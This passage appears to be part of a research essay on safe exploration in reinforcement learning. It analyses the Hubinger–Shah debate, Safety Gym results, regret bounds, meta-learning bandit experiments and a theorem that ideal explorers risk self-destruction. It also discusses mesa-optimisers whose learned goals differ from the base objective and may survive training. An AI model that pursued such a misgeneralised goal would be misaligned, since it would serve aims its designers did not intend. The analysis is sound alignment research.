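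Other researchers have developed more detailed measures of harm during training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) count the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. Twenty separate one-step touches of a hazard and one twenty-step stay inside it have the same total cost, but the longest run is 1 in the first case and 20 in the second. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which an algorithm has made 90% of its violations, which helps to separate early mistakes from those that continue.

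### Two readings of the same benchmark

In his first post, Hubinger described work like Safety Gym as reducing instrumental exploration. Shah disagreed, saying that these algorithms make exploration better rather than reduce it. If a robot crashes into a wall and violates a constraint, he said, they try to keep it from forgetting the experience and crashing again. Hubinger replied that this tended to mean better within-episode exploration for the base objective. Shah thought it was clearly across-episode exploration, because Safety Gym counts violations over all of training. He agreed that the base objective was the relevant one, since it includes the constraints and the policies weren't mesa-optimisers.

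The experimental design supports Shah. The policies were small feedforward networks, so a robot that bumped into a vase had no memory of it a few steps later. The layout also changed between episodes, so nothing specific to one layout was useful in the next. Anything the robots learned from a collision could therefore affect their later behaviour only through weight updates.

However, the cost rate depends on the objective as well as on exploration. PPO's reward contained no information about costs, so its robots had no reason to avoid hazards even after they had finished learning. The gap between PPO and the Lagrangian version is therefore mostly the effect of their different objectives. To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers would need to compare the costs incurred during training by two methods that have the same constraint and whose final policies have the same return and cost.

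In a second post, Hubinger adopted the across-episode reading and proposed defining safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration. He argued that the incentive engineers add for such exploration can work against the reward in the current episode, and that research on safe exploration tries to reduce that harm.

### An accident for whom?

Hubinger offered his definition to replace one he had taken from Shah, in which safe exploration means the agent makes no "accidental mistake". He asked whose point of view decides what counts as an accident and considered three answers. For an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, so the definition would cover most of AI safety. For the model, an accident is a failure that it didn't intend or wouldn't endorse afterwards. Judged by the loss function, an accident is any behaviour that scores badly, so every failure to generalise would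 be one.

The three answers can disagree about the same event:

| Event | Engineer | Model | Loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that seeks red things walks past a blue door to a red crate | Accident | Intended | Accident |
| The same agent takes a wrong turn and ends up at the blue door | Fine | Accident | Fine |
| An agent that seeks doors breaks a vase that the designers forgot to penalise | Accident | Fine | Fine |

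Hubinger thought the word made the most sense from the model's point of view. But that reading applies only to a coherent mesa-optimiser, and stopping such a model from making mistakes by its own standards just makes it more capable. In the second row, an agent with fewer accidents would reach the wrong target more reliably.

Shah replied that he had been reporting how machine-learning researchers use the term, not defending their definition as the best one. He agreed that the engineer's point of view makes little sense for powerful AI systems, but he thought it made a lot of sense for current ones, because engineers can use what they know to train a self-driving car without any collisions. He objected mainly to giving one name to two problems he considered nearly unrelated.

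Shah also asked for an example that would count as improving across-episode exploration but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger said he couldn't give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept. But on the engineer's definition, there are examples of both. Random network distillation found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, which improved the training data without preventing any accident that mattered. OpenAI mentions the reverse case, putting a barrier around a factory robot that is learning by trial and error. The barrier keeps people from getting hurt but doesn't change how the robot explores.

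### Are the constraints part of the base objective?

Hubinger raised a difficulty for his own definition. He would usually count the constraints as part of the base objective, specified slightly differently. Much of the work on Safety Gym would then be about outer alignment (choosing a base objective that matches what people want). It would be about exploration only to the extent that the constraints limit what happens across episodes.

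Whether one method "explores better by the base objective" than another can depend on whether that objective includes the cost. If it does, unconstrained PPO optimised the wrong objective in the benchmark, and its high cost rate is a failure of specification. If the base objective is the reward alone, PPO had the best or nearly the best score on it, and the constrained methods gave up reward to reduce a separate harm.

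Ray and colleagues discuss a related objection, that constraints only move the alignment problem to the cost function, which someone still has to write correctly. They respond that researchers could learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over between tasks. They conjecture that this would help, but their experiments used hand-written costs.

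Learned exploration is harder to separate from the rest of the objective. When the training objective includes an entropy bonus, the reward, the penalty and the bonus all act on the same weights. Hubinger pointed out that the other terms then implicitly limit the exploration term, since the network has to trade them off against each other. Improving the exploration therefore also changes what the objective as a whole rewards.

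### Regret over the whole sequence of episodes

The reader who proposed judging a learning algorithm by its total regret offered a way around the dispute. For N episodes, the total is

R_N = Σ (V* − G_n), summed over n = 1 to N

where V* is the expected return of the best possible policy and G_n is the return that the agent actually got in episode n. A crash adds to the total whether it happened in training or in use, and so does a reward that the agent missed because it was too timid to look for it. If catastrophes dominate the total, an algorithm with low regret has to be safe while still gathering information for later episodes. The reader concluded that safe exploration has the same goal as learning in general.

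This settles which stretch of time to measure but not the objective, because someone still has to decide how bad a crash is. Suppose one algorithm crashes five times while learning and otherwise loses 20 in reward, while a more cautious one never crashes but loses 100. The first has lower regret only if each crash counts as a loss of less than 16. Ray and colleagues kept safety separate from reward so that they wouldn't have to choose this number in advance.

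Researchers can instead add up the two kinds of loss separately. A theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the total constraint violation over all episodes. With high probability, only policies from an initial estimation phase can break the constraint, each by no more than a fixed amount, and every later policy is safe. Keeping separate totals still counts the whole sequence, as the commenter suggested, but doesn't require deciding how much weight a violation has relative to the other loss.

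### Testing four inferences

People discussing learned optimisers often draw broader conclusions from results about exploration. The table places four of these inferences in the two-by-two scheme.

| Inference | Where the evidence usually comes from | What the claim needs | Does the step hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that adapts to a bandit has developed a learning algorithm | Within episodes, base objective | The same, if learning means using past results; within episodes, mesa-objective, if it means a search with a goal | Yes in the first sense, no in the second |
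| An agent that explores values information | Either row, often with no objective | Within episodes, by an objective the agent acts on | Only if exploring depends on whether the information is useful |
| Better exploration makes an agent safer | Either row, by a reward that may leave out harm | Every episode in which harm matters, by a base objective that includes it | Only if the score counts that harm |
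| Better exploration brings an agent's goal closer to the base objective | Either row, in situations where the two objectives agree | Across episodes, by the base objective, in situations where they differ | Not in general |

### A learning algorithm "out of thin air"

The first inference comes from an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. He said that his group trained a recurrent network with reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, and that a second learning algorithm seemed to emerge inside it "out of thin air". According to a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, this happens when a system has memory and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights on a series of similar tasks. The network kept improving within a task after the researchers froze its weights. In tasks that switched between stable and volatile periods, it also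 adjusted how quickly it learned, much as people do.

An online summary of the interview in 2020 called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. Shah replied that it was basic reinforcement-learning theory. If an agent can't see everything that matters, the best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far. In this respect, an agent that learns which arm gives the most reward is like one that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is.

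In the three-pull bandit, the best policy tries the unknown arm, repeats it if it gave a reward of 1, and otherwise takes the safe arm. This policy only has to remember one result and doesn't have to compare plans. Training on the return favours it, which explains why it appears.

Shah accepted that one could describe such a network as containing a separate learning algorithm, but he thought the result was almost no evidence that the weights encode a search. Hubinger agreed that the result wasn't new and didn't reveal the network's internal structure. The summary's author later added a note that both disagreed with its conclusion.

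The experiment is still useful because the theory shows what the best policy would do, but not that training will find it. With 50 arms, RL² fell well short of that policy. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that training can find adaptive behaviour, since a one-result rule could not produce the adjustable learning speed.

How general the learned algorithm is is a separate question. A second forum post described a model trained on weather in which rainy days come in streaks. After seeing some rain, the model predicts more of it and improves on rainy days, but only because it has learned the pattern of its training data. The post's author at first called the bandit results significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common, then revised this to a small amount of evidence. Testing on unfamiliar tasks would help. Zheng and colleagues ran one such test, with reversed movement actions,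 and RL² did poorly.

### Exploring because the information is useful

An agent may explore for reasons unrelated to what it will learn. We can tell some of these reasons apart in the two-armed bandit by changing the number of pulls left. The table shows how often four kinds of agent would choose an arm they have never tried.

| Agent | 1 pull left | 2 left | 3 left | 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
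| ε-greedy, with ε at 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Earns a bonus of 0.3 for trying an unfamiliar arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With three or more pulls left, the novelty-seeker behaves like the Bayes-optimal agent, so an experiment that only records whether an agent tried the unknown arm can't distinguish them. The pseudo-Thompson sampling that Rentschler and Roberts proposed is one way a network might explore without regard for whether it can later use what it learns.

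Some agents seek information, but not to get more reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a "knowledge-seeking" agent that picks whatever it expects to change its beliefs most. Even with a safe arm that pays 0.6, it would pull an arm that pays either 0.5 or 0, which a reward-seeking agent would leave alone. So a second test is to offer an agent information that would change its beliefs but could not increase its reward.

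Passing both tests would show that an agent's exploration tracks the value of information under some objective, but not that the agent calculates this value. Training on bandits of many lengths could produce a habit of exploring early in an episode and stopping later, so researchers would also need to test lengths and payoffs that the agent hadn't seen in training. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in every test, researchers can't tell from the results which one gives the information its value.

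### Does better exploration make an agent safer?

Learning from less experience can make exploration safer by reducing the number of harmful mistakes an agent makes while learning. Ray joked in the forum discussion that, with current methods, an agent has to hit a wall millions of times before it learns to avoid one. If a better method needs a tenth as many collisions to learn this, the robot does a tenth of the damage. Ray thought that, for the moment, learning more from less experience probably did make exploration safer. But he expected that engineers might eventually have to trade off learning quickly about safety against learning quickly about other things.

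Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent meeting a very strong standard of exploration will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they regard as incapacitation for an advanced agent. The standard, called strong asymptotic optimality, requires that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches the best it could get from its current position. No finite experience rules out every such environment, so the agent has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at some action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

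The theorem assumes that the environment never lets the agent collect near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that could do so could stop exploring. It also concerns a single endless life without resets. Most research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Resetting a simulator after each episode has much the same effect.

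A destroyed agent still meets this standard of optimality, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more. Total regret measured from the start includes the loss. If each day is worth 1 and the agent destroys itself on day 10 of 1,000, it loses about 990 compared with the best policy from the start, but nothing compared with the best policy from its current position. "Better exploration" can therefore mean opposite things depending on which comparison a researcher makes.

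The result disproves the general inference, because these agents become excellent explorers by a precise standard and come to harm as a result. It doesn't show that exploration usually makes agents more dangerous in practice. Few engineers need an agent that succeeds in every conceivable environment, and an agent with good prior knowledge can avoid a cliff without testing it.

Two remedies restrict what the agent may explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when the mentor's actions would be more informative. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It is only as safe as the mentor's exploration. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the agent sample several models of how the world might work and choose behaviour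 that satisfies the constraints in all of them. They prove that the agent is safe throughout learning with high probability, under certain regularity conditions, and they test it on real robots. Both methods are designed to limit harm while the agent is still learning, and that harm has to be counted in any argument from exploration to safety.

### Does better exploration improve the goal?

More exploration corrects an agent's goal only if it produces situations where pursuing the wrong goal earns a different reward from pursuing the right one. If the arrow and the end of the maze are always in the same room, an arrow-seeking agent can visit 10,000 varied mazes, explore very well by the usual measures and get better at reaching the arrow, without ever seeing evidence against its goal.

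The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws a related distinction between exploring what to do and exploring why to do it during training. A model could take the same actions and earn the same reward in two runs for different reasons, so the reward can't select between those reasons. The post treats this as both a danger and an opportunity, because designers might be able to influence a model's motives without blocking the behaviour that earns high reward. The post gives an argument rather than an experimental result, but it explains why a wider search over actions doesn't necessarily improve the model's goal.

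Hubinger wanted researchers to find out when across-episode exploration improves a model's ability to reach its current goal and when it improves the goal itself. He worried that designers, who have to supply the incentive, could get this wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to an answer. They built an adversary that, in the cheese maze, taught agents the right goal with far fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed.

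That success depended on searching for situations where the goals disagreed and on giving a correct reward in them. Better exploration can supply evidence against a wrong goal, but even then the weight updates may not remove that goal. Brown and Young's agents often kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

### What a paper has to state

To make a claim about better exploration checkable, a paper has to state what is exploring, over what period, and which objective the researchers use to score it. "CPO explores more safely than PPO" leaves out all three. Ray and colleagues' data support the more precise claim that, over the whole of training, CPO's cost rate was about 65% of PPO's on average across 18 environments. The designers wrote the cost function, and PPO never received the cost signal. This claim belongs in the across-episode row and the base-objective column, provided that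 the constraint counts as part of the base objective.

In the same terms, Botvinick's observation is that a recurrent network with frozen weights used results from earlier in a task to earn more of the designers' reward later in that task. Researchers can test this by wiping the network's memory halfway through the task. To claim that the network was also searching for ways to reach a goal of its own, they would have to find the search inside the network and separately identify its objective.
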